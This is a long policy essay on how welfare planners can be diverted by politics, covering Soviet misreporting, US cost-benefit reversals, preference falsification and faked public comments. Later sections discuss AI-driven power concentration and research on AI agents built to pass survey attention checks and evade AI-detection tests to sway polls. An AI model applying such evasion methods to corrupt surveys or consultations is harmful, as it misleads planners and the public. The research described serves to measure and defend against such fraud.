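The city could run a trial to find out whether a campaign for vegetables was welcome. Before the trial, the city would ask every household which methods it would accept, such as cooking lessons, adverts or an order form that makes ready meals hard to find. It would then run the campaign for a random half of the households and compare the two halves, to separate the campaign's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Three months after the campaign ended, the city would explain exactly how it had worked, correct anything misleading in it, and let everyone choose again.

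Suppose the campaign leads 100 more households to choose vegetables. If 90 of them had agreed to the method and still choose vegetables after the wait and the explanation, the influence was probably welcome. It was probably unwelcome if 80 go back to ready meals when they learn that the leaflets exaggerated the health risks. The result would be harder to judge if most of them had refused the method beforehand but were grateful afterwards, as Diana might be. A planner that gives people authority over their own lives should count the refusal, while one that treats preferences only as evidence could give more weight to the gratitude, especially if the households were also healthier.

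Explaining to people how the planner changed what they want works better for small changes than for large ones. A household that learns why it bought more carrots can easily reconsider, but a committed conspiracy theorist may be proud of how he came to his beliefs. For changes that large, the planner should rely more on what the person agreed to beforehand and on whether the new beliefs are accurate.

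The trial also suggests a better way for the mayor to judge the food department. If the mayor counts the preferences households stated before the leaflets went out, the department's score stays at 800 until it finds more vegetables. That would be unfair to the department if some households had really learned to like ready meals. The mayor could allow for this by updating a household's recorded preference only if it had agreed to the method and kept its new choice three months after the leaflets stopped.

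## How political incentives turn a welfare planner to other ends

A mayor who judges the food department fairly still has to win an election. The department gives him a budget, a fleet of vans and a list of what every household eats. He can use these for his own purposes, or let officials use them for theirs, without announcing that the city has stopped aiming at welfare.

| What changes | An example in the city |
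|---|---|
| The objective or its weights | Gains in the north, where the mayor's voters live, count for more than gains in the south |
| The measure | The department counts boxes delivered and stops counting boxes thrown away |
| Reports from below | Depot managers say they can pack fewer boxes than they really can |
| The use of results | The mayor publishes a survey if it favours his supplier and withholds it if it doesn't |
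| The purpose | The police start using delivery records to trace people |

Weights are easy to manipulate because the planner has to choose some. Suppose £10,000 would add 300 points of well-being in the south or 200 in the north. The south should get the money if all points count equally, but the north should get it if a point there counts more than 1.5 times as much. The mayor can justify the higher weight by saying that northerners have had a hard few years. Bergson and Samuelson left the weights to ethical judgement, so the mathematics of a social welfare function doesn't rule this out.

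A government can use people's information for a new purpose long after they handed it over. In 2025 US health officials gave immigration authorities personal data about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The enrollees had supplied the data to get medical care.

### What Soviet planners wanted

Bergson spent much of his later career measuring the Soviet economy. To add tanks, steel and shoes into one total, he had to decide whose valuation to use. In a market economy, prices are a rough guide to what consumers want. Soviet households could choose among the goods in the shops, but planners decided what the shops stocked. If people queued for shoes, the state could raise the tax on shoes instead of making more. Bergson therefore distinguished consumers' preferences from planners' preferences, the leadership's ranking of what the economy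 should produce.

A planner that follows its own preferences may have a consistent social welfare function and maximise it competently, but it drops Samuelson's condition that an outcome must rank higher when people get more of what they want. Bergson estimated that household consumption fell from about four-fifths of Soviet national product in 1928 to little more than half in 1937, as investment and defence grew.

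Those figures don't prove that the leaders had abandoned welfare. The leaders said steel mills would mean more shoes later, and a planner that cares about future people might also choose high investment. Their defence is much less plausible for 1932 and 1933, when the state kept exporting grain during a famine that killed millions.

### Officials with their own aims and their own mistakes

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled a government that tries to raise as much revenue as it can. They thought that people writing a constitution should prepare for such a government, though they did not claim that every government behaves this way.

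Suppose shops sell sugary drinks at cost. They would sell 1,000 a day with no tax, and they lose five sales for each penny of tax. Each drink does its buyer 20p of harm that the buyer ignores. A planner that aims at welfare would set the tax at 20p, which raises £180 a day. A government that wants revenue would maximise

t × (1,000 − 5t)

where t is the tax in pence. The best rate for it is 100p, which raises £500. At that rate, people give up 400 more drinks a day, each worth at least as much to them as its cost and its harm together. The loss comes to £160 a day. The government could call either rate a health tax, and voters who don't know the size of the harm couldn't tell which kind of government they had.

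Well-meaning officials can also do damage. The economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that evidence of human irrationality should make people trust governments less, because officials and voters are human too and have weaker reasons to correct their mistakes than people choosing for themselves. Suppose choosing the wrong boiler costs a household £100 a year. A household that chooses for itself can save that £100 by finding out which boiler is best. If voters choose one boiler for everybody, and each voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, her expected saving from finding out is a hundredth of a penny a year. Glaeser added that a company can persuade a few officials more cheaply than it can persuade millions of buyers.

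Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer made a similar case in 2015, under the name behavioural public choice. They argued that regulators share the public's biases, such as excessive fear of unfamiliar risks, and may write those biases into law. They also criticised US agencies for counting buyers' own fuel savings as most of the benefit of energy-efficiency rules. The agencies assumed that buyers undervalued these savings, but buyers may have had good reasons to prefer a less efficient car.

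But firms have bad incentives too. A seller earns as much from a mistaken buyer as from any other. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition pushes firms to exploit buyers' mistakes, because a firm that won't loses business to one that will. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, complains that people often judge one institution by how it would ideally work and another by how it has failed in the past.

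Glaeser's argument is most convincing for things like bread, which people buy often enough to learn from their mistakes. Most people choose a pension only a few times and discover a bad choice decades later. A regulator that compares thousands of pensions may well understand them better than savers do, even if each official has little personally at stake.

### False reports in Soviet planning

Soviet planners depended on factory managers to tell them what factories could produce. Managers earned large bonuses for meeting their targets and often none for falling slightly short, so they had good reason to want easy targets. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet managers and officials who had emigrated, and described in 1957 how managers understated their capacity and hoarded materials. Managers called this hidden reserve *strakhovka*, or insurance.

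Planners knew about this and raised the targets to compensate. Suppose two factories can each make 100 tractors, and planners set each target a quarter above what the manager reports.

| | Real capacity | Reported capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who understates | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Manager who tells the truth | 100 | 100 | 125 |

The padding corrects the first manager's understated report, but it also makes the honest manager miss his target and lose his bonus, so next year he will probably understate as well. Trusting everyone would not solve the problem, because the first manager would then get a target of 80.

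They also tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, which economists call the ratchet effect. A manager who produced 120 tractors against a target of 100 could expect a target near 120 the following year, so it was safer to produce 102.

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus formula meant to encourage managers to report honestly. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1976. Planners propose a target, the manager pledges an amount, and the bonus depends on the target, the pledge and the output. Suppose the target is 100 units, the basic bonus is 100 roubles, and the manager can produce 120 units. He gets 3 roubles for each unit he pledges above the target and 2 for each unit he produces above his pledge, and loses 5 for each unit he falls short of it.

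| Pledge | Bonus in roubles |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 + (2 × 20) = 140 |
| 120 | 100 + (3 × 20) = 160 |
| 130 | 100 + (3 × 30) − (5 × 10) = 140 |

Telling the truth earns the manager the most, as long as he thinks only about this year. If planners raise next year's target to 120, he earns the extra 60 roubles once and then has to produce 120 every year to get the basic bonus. Weitzman's single-year analysis does not solve this problem.

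Managers also pursued the measure instead of its purpose. Khrushchev complained publicly that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output by weight. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

Hayek's objection to planning would apply even if every manager were honest, because some knowledge is hard to pass on. The Soviet managers withheld knowledge they could have passed on. Better computers would not have helped planners much while these managers supplied the data. Independent measurements would have helped, and a modern planner could get many more of them from sensors and till records. But that planner would still depend on the people who install the sensors and choose what to count.

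### Two reversals of Circular A-4

US agencies publish their cost-benefit analyses, so outsiders can see when the method changes. On 31 January 2025, President Trump issued the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). It required the Office of Management and Budget to return from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance for these analyses, to the 2003 version. The budget office made the change on 12 February, according to the White House list of its memoranda.

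| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly discount on future benefits | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| Gains to poorer people | Same value per dollar | Agencies may give them extra weight |
| Whose benefits count | Mainly those of US residents | A global view |

The discount rate matters most for distant benefits. A benefit worth $1 billion in 50 years' time counts as $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. The income weights could be just as important. The 2023 version suggested a weight of

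(median income ÷ the person's income)^1.4

so a $100 gain to someone on half the median income would count as $264.

The executive order gives reasons for cutting regulation, such as its cost to households and to economic growth, but none for preferring the 2003 method. The economist Joseph Cordes (2026), who reviewed a draft of the 2023 version for the government, writes in a comment that research had advanced enough by then to justify a substantial revision. But the 2023 version also came from an administration that wanted stricter climate rules, and its lower discount rate and global view both make such rules look better. In April 2025 the budget office also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

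Other parts of the order changed the objective more directly. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prevents it. For the 2025 financial year, the total cost of new regulations, after subtracting savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". This cap ignores benefits, so a rule that costs businesses $10 million and saves the public $100 million uses as much of an agency's allowance as one that costs the same and saves nothing.

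The administration could reply that lower costs raise growth and so make people better off, and the order does name a high quality of life as a goal. An elected president also has the authority to set priorities. But a cap on costs can't show whether repealing a particular rule makes people better off, since that depends on what the rule did for them.

In October 2025 the budget office also sped up repeals. According to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), it set presumptive deadlines of 14 or 28 days for reviewing them and told agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules that are unlawful on their face. Without public comment, outsiders lose one of their main chances to point out a benefit the agency has missed.

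### Health benefits without a dollar value

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a change with larger effects in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. For decades it had calculated this value by estimating how much a rule would clean the air, how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and what people would pay to avoid those risks. For deaths, it relied mostly on the extra wages that workers require for dangerous jobs, along with a few surveys. The dollar values were therefore one of the main ways ordinary people's preferences entered the analysis.

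The EPA stopped putting dollar values on these benefits in a final rule on emissions from gas turbines. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes the rule as part of a routine review that the law requires every eight years. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, the agency says its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and the effects have become less certain. It will keep estimating emissions, and according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, it says it will return to dollar values when it is confident enough in the modelling.

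The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that, according to an internal email, the language used for turbines would go into all proposals from the EPA's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

A single figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, as the EPA says, and the usual remedy is to publish a range. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year and prevent between 5 and 40 deaths, and people would pay $10 million to prevent each one. The benefit is then between $50 million and $400 million, so the rule is probably worth having. If the agency leaves the benefit blank, readers see only the $100 million cost. The agency publishes its estimates of industry's costs even though they are uncertain too. Resources for the Future, a research institute, objects that the turbine analysis covers only the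 costs to the regulated industry.

The final turbine rule is also weaker than the Biden administration's proposal. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* says the rule requires the more effective pollution controls only for large new turbines in heavy use and will cut emissions significantly less than the proposal would have. Without dollar values, the public can't easily compare the health benefits given up with the money saved. Bloomberg Government's *Muting Health Costs in Air Rules Eases Deregulation* (2026) says people use these analyses to hold the government to account.

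Courts may not stop the change. In remarks republished by his law firm, Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits, but that courts have not settled exactly how (Bracewell, 2026). The legal scholar Dan Farber was still objecting in November. He calls the EPA's claims of huge savings from repeals "a house of cards" (Farber, 2026, *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*) and says that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they repeal (Farber, 2026, *Regulatory Blind Spots*).

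This shows that an agency can make weaker rules look better without claiming that people value their health less, though it doesn't show what any official privately wanted.

### A simulated planner that cannot violate rights

Fernández Salguero's benchmark compares planning with markets in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. A planner estimates demand with some error, works out what each sector must produce to supply the others, and gives priority to essential goods. In an ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A "meta-market" adds stronger hedging and smoother prices.

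The program then scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and rights violations. It computes a weighted sum of these scores as the total loss, so lower is better. It repeats this with 25 sets of weights.

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

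The planner beat the meta-market in every economy with every set of weights, and again in all 100 further economies. But Fernández Salguero lists several reasons not to treat this as evidence for real planning. The program places firms in sectors at random and lets none of them move, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. The planner supplies every sector. It also has information about how the sectors depend on one another, while the firms produce without buying inputs.

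The most serious political problem is that the program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero. It searches for combinations of conditions, such as corruption and the capture of institutions, that would make the planner do badly, but no amount of capture can make this planner spy on anyone or ration food unfairly. The benchmark therefore assumes that people in power would not use a planner to violate rights.

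Even removing that assumption might not change the ranking. Suppose rights violations were scored from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 0.13. If a planner violated rights as badly as possible, its loss would rise from about 0.10 to 0.23, still below the meta-market's 0.27. Fernández Salguero suggests treating rights as limits instead, so that the program would discard any outcome that violates them before comparing the rest.

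The benchmark also tests whether people gain by exaggerating their needs. Each person's allocation A is what they ask for divided by the average request, and their utility is

A − 0.42d² − 0.38A

where d is the proportional gap between the request and an audit of the person's needs. The last term applies only if the gap is more than 24%. When everyone exaggerated by between 15% and 140%, utility fell by 0.67 on average, and the audit caught 91% of the lies.

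The test makes lying unusually unrewarding, so it is weak evidence that this approach would have stopped Soviet managers from lying. If everyone exaggerates at once, the average allocation stays at 1, so the group gains nothing and loses the penalties. But a household that lies alone can gain. Suppose it has average needs, asks for 20% too much, and the audit measures its needs exactly. Its allocation is 1.2 and its penalty is about 0.02, so it ends up with about 1.18 instead of 1. Soviet planners also had no audit nearly as good as this one.

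### How AI planning could concentrate power

If AI makes central control more efficient, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the café chain suggests, the people at the centre may also gain political power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways this could happen. Large organisations can spend more on lobbying. Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select the news can influence what voters know. And if AI makes some skills less valuable, people may invest less in education, even though education tends to support democracy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the centre to account than on centralisation itself.

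In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic because they mostly process information, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle in the 19th century, while the telegraph and later inventions made people's ability to process information more useful. The number of networkers grew enormously, and Myerson thinks this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace networkers, so companies and government departments could grow larger while fewer people direct them. Myerson calls such predictions informed speculation.

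Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments attend to what people want partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices. A ruler who treats citizens badly enough loses their work, and soldiers or clerks may refuse his orders. If AI systems earned most of the taxable income and did most of the state's work, a ruler would lose much less by mistreating people. They compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They accept that a state run largely by AI might work well in many respects, with less crime and less petty corruption.

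An AI system that ran the Soviet tractor factories could report their true capacity, and planners would no longer need to pad their targets. But hiding some of that capacity also let Soviet managers protect their workers from impossible targets. A planner that no longer depends on people for information loses one of the limits on what it can demand of them.

One reply is that retired people pay relatively little tax and don't serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else. Another reply is that Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence, although Norway had those institutions before the oil. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming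 that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is fair, since a society whose economy and government were breaking down might struggle to keep building advanced AI.

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how likely it is. *The political-economic risks of AI* treats extreme concentration of power as a tail risk and says AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, but calls its scope highly uncertain. Its main concern is that once AI systems run the economy, the government and the military, the few people who choose the systems' goals could end up making all the important decisions, a much larger version of the mayor's choice of weights.

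### Governments that already use algorithms

Governments have so far used AI for narrower tasks. Austria's public employment service built a statistical model that sorted jobseekers by their chance of finding work, to concentrate expensive support on people in the middle group. A published version lowered a person's score for being a woman, and lowered it further if she cared for relatives. The model's predictions may have been accurate, since employers do discriminate, but using them to decide who gets help was a choice about whom the service was for. Austria's data protection authority ordered a halt in 2020, before the planned nationwide launch, and a long court dispute followed.

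In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a team Trump had set up to cut spending and regulation, had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that no law requires. The team aimed to eliminate half of all regulations. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. A regulation can prevent deaths even if no law requires it, so a tool that applied this test perfectly could still recommend repealing rules that make people better off.

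## Whether a duty to respect preferences limits political misuse

Suppose the law required the food department to send each household the box it wants. The mayor could still hire a friend as the supplier, but he couldn't send ready meals to people who want vegetables just because his friend makes ready meals. Some defenders of this duty accept that a well-run planner could do better by overruling people. They want to bind the planner anyway, because whoever controls it next may not run it well.

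The argument goes back at least to 1742, when David Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be "a knave". Farrant and Paganelli call this the classic statement of worst-case thinking, and note that Brennan and Buchanan saw their model of a revenue-maximising government as a return to it. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan add that economists who expect people to use market power for their own ends must expect the same of people with political power. Glaeser (2006) argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* that governments have repeatedly abused paternalism to serve special interests or extend their own authority. But a history of abuse doesn't show how common abuse has to be before binding the planner to people's preferences does more good than harm.

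### When binding the planner pays

A planner is "free" if it may overrule preferences and "bound" if it may not. The numbers below are invented and measure welfare relative to having no planner.

| | Run in good faith | Diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Free planner | 10 | −30 |
| Bound planner | 6 | −5 |

If p is the chance of diversion, the free planner is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p on average and the bound planner 6(1 − p) − 5p. Binding is better when

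p > (10 − 6) ÷ ((10 − 6) + (30 − 5)) = 4/29

which is about 14%. The threshold is low because binding gives up only 4 points when the planner is honest and saves 25 when it isn't. Above about 55%, even the bound planner does more harm than good, and people would be better off with no planner.

These figures assume that rulers can't tamper with preferences. If they can shape what people want, or fake the evidence of it, they can obey the rule and still get most of what they are after. If a diverted bound planner then causes a loss of 25 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 4/9, or about 44%.

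That result is worse for the argument than it looks, because binding the planner is never the best option. A free planner is best when the chance of diversion is below 25%. Above 25%, a free planner does more harm than good, and it is best to have no planner. With the other numbers unchanged, binding is the best of the three at some level of risk only if the harm from a diverted bound planner is less than 18.

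The model also gives both planners the same chance of diversion, although a planner with less power is less tempting to divert. At a 20% chance of diversion, the free planner is worth 2. If binding cut the chance to 10%, the bound planner would be worth 2.9 even with corrupted preferences. Some critics expect binding to raise the chance instead, because they think rules that treat officials as knaves turn them into knaves. *In defense of knavish constitutions* replies that politics makes officials knavish under any constitution, and that constitutions with guardrails cultivate virtue better than those without.

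The duty must also be hard to repeal. The White House could reverse its guidance on cost-benefit analysis because it had issued that guidance itself. A duty to follow preferences would restrain a president only if it came from a legislature or a constitution.

### People who hide what they want

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when a person chooses to express a preference in public that differs from the one she would express without social pressure (Econlib, *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). For example, a shopkeeper who needs a licence from the city may tell its interviewer that he loves the mayor's ready meals even though he doesn't.

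Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part. Suppose ten residents all dislike the food department. The first will complain whatever happens. The second and third will each complain once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first complains, so the other nine appear contented to the city. If the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other complaint, she complains, the third follows, and soon all ten have complained, even though nobody's opinion of the department has changed.

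Researchers use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their views. They show half of a sample three harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the president. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% support the president, and nobody has had to reveal their opinion of him. If 74% say they support him when asked directly, the gap suggests that about 14% are pretending.

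*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared the two methods in 264 cases. In 21 studies under authoritarian governments, people overstated their support by an average of 14.2 percentage points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. That is enough to reverse a decision, since a supplier that 43% of people wanted would appear to have 57% support. On questions about gay people, the bias was not distinguishable from zero.

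The figure for authoritarian countries may be too high. Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues found in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* that list experiments put Vladimir Putin's support 10 to 20 points below opinion polls, but their placebo tests suggested that the method itself produces low estimates. *In Search of Self-Censorship* reports that people in many autocracies skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do, but that self-censorship was higher where the ruler faced no electoral competition.

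People also hide their views from their neighbours. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes research by Luca Braghieri in which concern about social image made public political statements up to 50% less informative. A planner can reduce this problem by collecting answers in private, as in a secret ballot.

### Faked comments and survey answers

A secret ballot doesn't help if nobody checks who is voting. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It had received more than 22 million public comments on the repeal, and New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. According to WNKY's *NY AG*, an industry group spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents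 each. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A single college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million opposing the repeal (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

The fake comments probably didn't decide the matter, since the commission's chairman had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived. US agencies also don't have to treat comments as votes. A planner with a duty to follow what people say would be easier to mislead, and people would have more reason to try.

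A more recent case from southern California is harder to assess. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, though its staff thought the fees would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. A campaign had sent the board more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. Government Technology reported this in *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Five replies are too few to show how many comments were fake, and nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

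AI-generated comments don't yet seem to have flooded every proceeding. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two communications proceedings through an AI detector, which classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. But those comments came mostly from companies and interest groups with lawyers, so they are weak evidence about mass campaigns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments.

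Even an honest comment written with AI can mislead the planner about how much its sender understands. In an experiment in *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), AI made comments easier to write at every level of education and improved their quality, but it didn't help people understand the policy better. A planner looking for informed preferences therefore couldn't identify them by how well a comment was written.

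Surveys have a similar weakness. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 such respondents, all instructed to favour one candidate, would have changed who was leading in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents each.

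Such respondents seem to be rare on some survey platforms and common on others. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers had met in person. An earlier study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% from a thirteenth. A survey company paid for that study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

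Zhang and colleagues also had an expert who knew their tests build an AI respondent to evade them. It passed every test it attempted and cost $6.23 per survey. They conclude that this is too expensive for someone who wants the $1 payment for taking part. But someone who wants to change a policy could run 52 such respondents for only about $324, if they could also get the respondents onto the survey panel.

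Fraud can mislead a planner even when nobody has a political aim. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes a Californian health survey that received 1.4 fraudulent responses for every valid one. The fraudulent responses reported shorter waits for children's specialists, so a planner that trusted them would have underestimated how much help families needed. Interviewing people face to face almost eliminates the problem, according to *Public opinion trends in American society*, but it costs much more.

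### Choices with the good options removed

Faking choices is harder. To fake 100 orders for ready meals, someone would have to collect 100 boxes in other people's names, and the households that went without would complain. But a mayor who controls the options can shift orders without faking them. He could make people collect vegetable boxes on Tuesday mornings from a depot outside town while delivering ready meals to the door. If vegetable orders then fell from 400 to 150, the records would be accurate, and the mayor could say he was giving people what they chose.

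Companies can do this too. In *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, the economist Naidu describes how New York City used data from food delivery apps to set minimum pay for their couriers. The apps responded by limiting when couriers could work. If the city had then judged how much couriers wanted to work by their hours, it would have mistaken the apps' limits for the couriers' preferences. Naidu also notes that a planner can't simply use observed demand, because demand depends on the price that someone has set.

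| Evidence | How to corrupt it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Send them in other people's names | Contact a random sample of senders |
| Online surveys | Add AI respondents | Repeat the survey face to face |
| Answers given under pressure | Make people afraid or ashamed | Ask in private, or use a list experiment |
| Choices | Remove the other options or make them worse | Offer a random group all the options on equal terms |

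Outsiders can therefore manipulate statements more easily than choices, perhaps with little more than an internet connection, while whoever runs the planner can more easily manipulate choices by controlling the available options. The duty is meant to restrain the people in charge, so a planner bound to follow choices also needs a rule about which options it must keep available. For goods that nobody can buy individually, such as clean air, the planner has to rely on statements instead and protect them from manipulation.

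Neither people's choices nor what they say they want shows whether the planner has shaped their preferences. Marginal Revolution's *Scream this from the rooftops* (2005) quotes Glaeser's warning that a bureaucracy skilled at changing people's beliefs for their own good is "inherently dangerous" and could easily serve other ends. A duty to follow preferences protects people from such misuse only if it also limits how the planner may influence what they want.

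### Other safeguards

The same model can show what other safeguards would have to achieve. The numbers below are again invented, and the chance of diversion starts at 20%.

| Safeguard | Good faith | Diverted | Chance of diversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free planner) | 10 | −30 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Duty to follow preferences | 6 | −5 | 20% | 3.8 |
| The same duty, with corrupted preferences | 6 | −25 | 20% | −0.2 |
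| Opt-outs | 9 | −15 | 20% | 4.2 |
| Published objectives and weights | 10 | −30 | 15% | 4.0 |
| Appeal to a court | 9 | −10 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Two competing planners | 8 | −30 | 4% | 6.5 |
| Public feedback on experiments | 10 | −20 | 15% | 5.5 |

Different numbers would change the order, so what matters is whether each safeguard could really do what its row assumes.

Opt-outs reduce the damage from political misuse because people can leave a planner that treats them badly. A household can refuse a food box, for example. But people can't opt out of some harms, such as dirty air, and even when they can opt out, they may have to give up too much to do it. Americans on Medicaid could have kept their data from the government only by giving up their health insurance.

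Publishing the objective and its weights would expose a mayor who multiplied northerners' gains by 1.5, but people would also need some way to stop him. The White House's 2025 change to its cost-benefit guidance was public, for example, and still went ahead. If publication has no drawbacks, it must cut the chance of diversion from 20% to about 15% to do as well as an uncorrupted duty to follow preferences.

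The court's row assumes that a diverted planner would do harm at a steady rate over three years and that a judge stops it after one year. It also takes a point off the honest planner, because opponents can sue that planner too. Courts are most useful when officials break a written rule, and can do much less when an elected government lawfully changes the rule.

Adding a second planner doesn't improve the average if each serves half the population and nobody can switch. It does help if people can move to whichever planner is still honest. If the two are independent, the chance that both go wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the same mayor controls both, that chance returns to 20% and the average falls to 0.4, which is worse than a single planner with no safeguard.

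Naidu proposes letting the public judge the planner's experiments. He objects that social experiments usually test policies on people with little power, such as the global poor or people accused of crimes, and report the results to administrators. He wants the results to go to the people in the experiment, so that they can use them when they debate what to do next. In the city, households could see the results of a vegetable box trial and then vote on whether to continue it. Good evidence might persuade some sceptics, and a planner that had to win such votes would find it harder to hide a bad policy.

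Naidu accepts that constant experiments would be extremely oppressive without democratic legitimacy. He also asks whether governments could use the planning apparatus against dissidents. The mayor could also avoid embarrassment by never testing his friend's meals. Residents would therefore need some power to choose what the city tests, and a secret ballot on the results.

### Good policies the duty would block

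In the model, binding an honest planner leads to an average loss of 4 points, but the average doesn't show how that loss is distributed. People who already have what they want might lose almost nothing under the duty, while people who have learned to ask for little, like Sen's widows, could lose a great deal.

A duty to follow purchases would also favour the rich. Naidu points out that markets in the standard economic model maximise "wealth-weighted utility". If each person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what she spends, her weight in that sum is proportional to her wealth, so someone with £200,000 counts ten times as much as someone with £20,000. A planner bound to follow such a market would apply those weights even if its officials were honest. Giving everyone an equal budget, as Feeding America roughly did for the people its food banks served, removes this bias for the goods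 the budget covers. Relying on public comments wouldn't remove it, because people can pay for comments too.

But a duty to count preferences can also protect good policies. If the law had required the Environmental Protection Agency to count what people would pay for cleaner air, the agency couldn't have left that figure out of its analysis of gas turbines. A planner could be required to count and publish people's preferences without being required to follow them. Officials could still overrule people, but they would have to do it openly and give a reason.

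### Comparing agencies with more and less discretion

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could measure, namely how often people in power divert planners, how much harm this does, and how much good a free planner does when it is honest. It would be better to study agencies whose discretion changed at random, or for reasons unrelated to how much legislatures trusted them, than to compare agencies that have wide discretion with agencies that have little. That comparison would mislead, because legislatures may give more discretion to agencies they already trust.

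In one such case, Indonesia's government replaced deliveries of subsidised rice with electronic food vouchers in 2018 and 2019. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied 105 districts, some of which the government had randomly chosen to switch earlier. Local leaders had often shared the rice among more families than the rules allowed. Vouchers went directly to the families on the official list, who received 46% more aid than similar families in districts that had not yet switched. Among the poorest 15% of households, poverty fell by a fifth.

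This supports limiting local officials' discretion more than it supports following preferences, because families could spend the vouchers only on a few foods such as rice and eggs. Some leaders may also have shared the rice because they thought it was fair, which is not diversion. A trial could separate the effects of limiting discretion and following preferences by giving some districts rice under strict rules, others restricted vouchers, and others cash.

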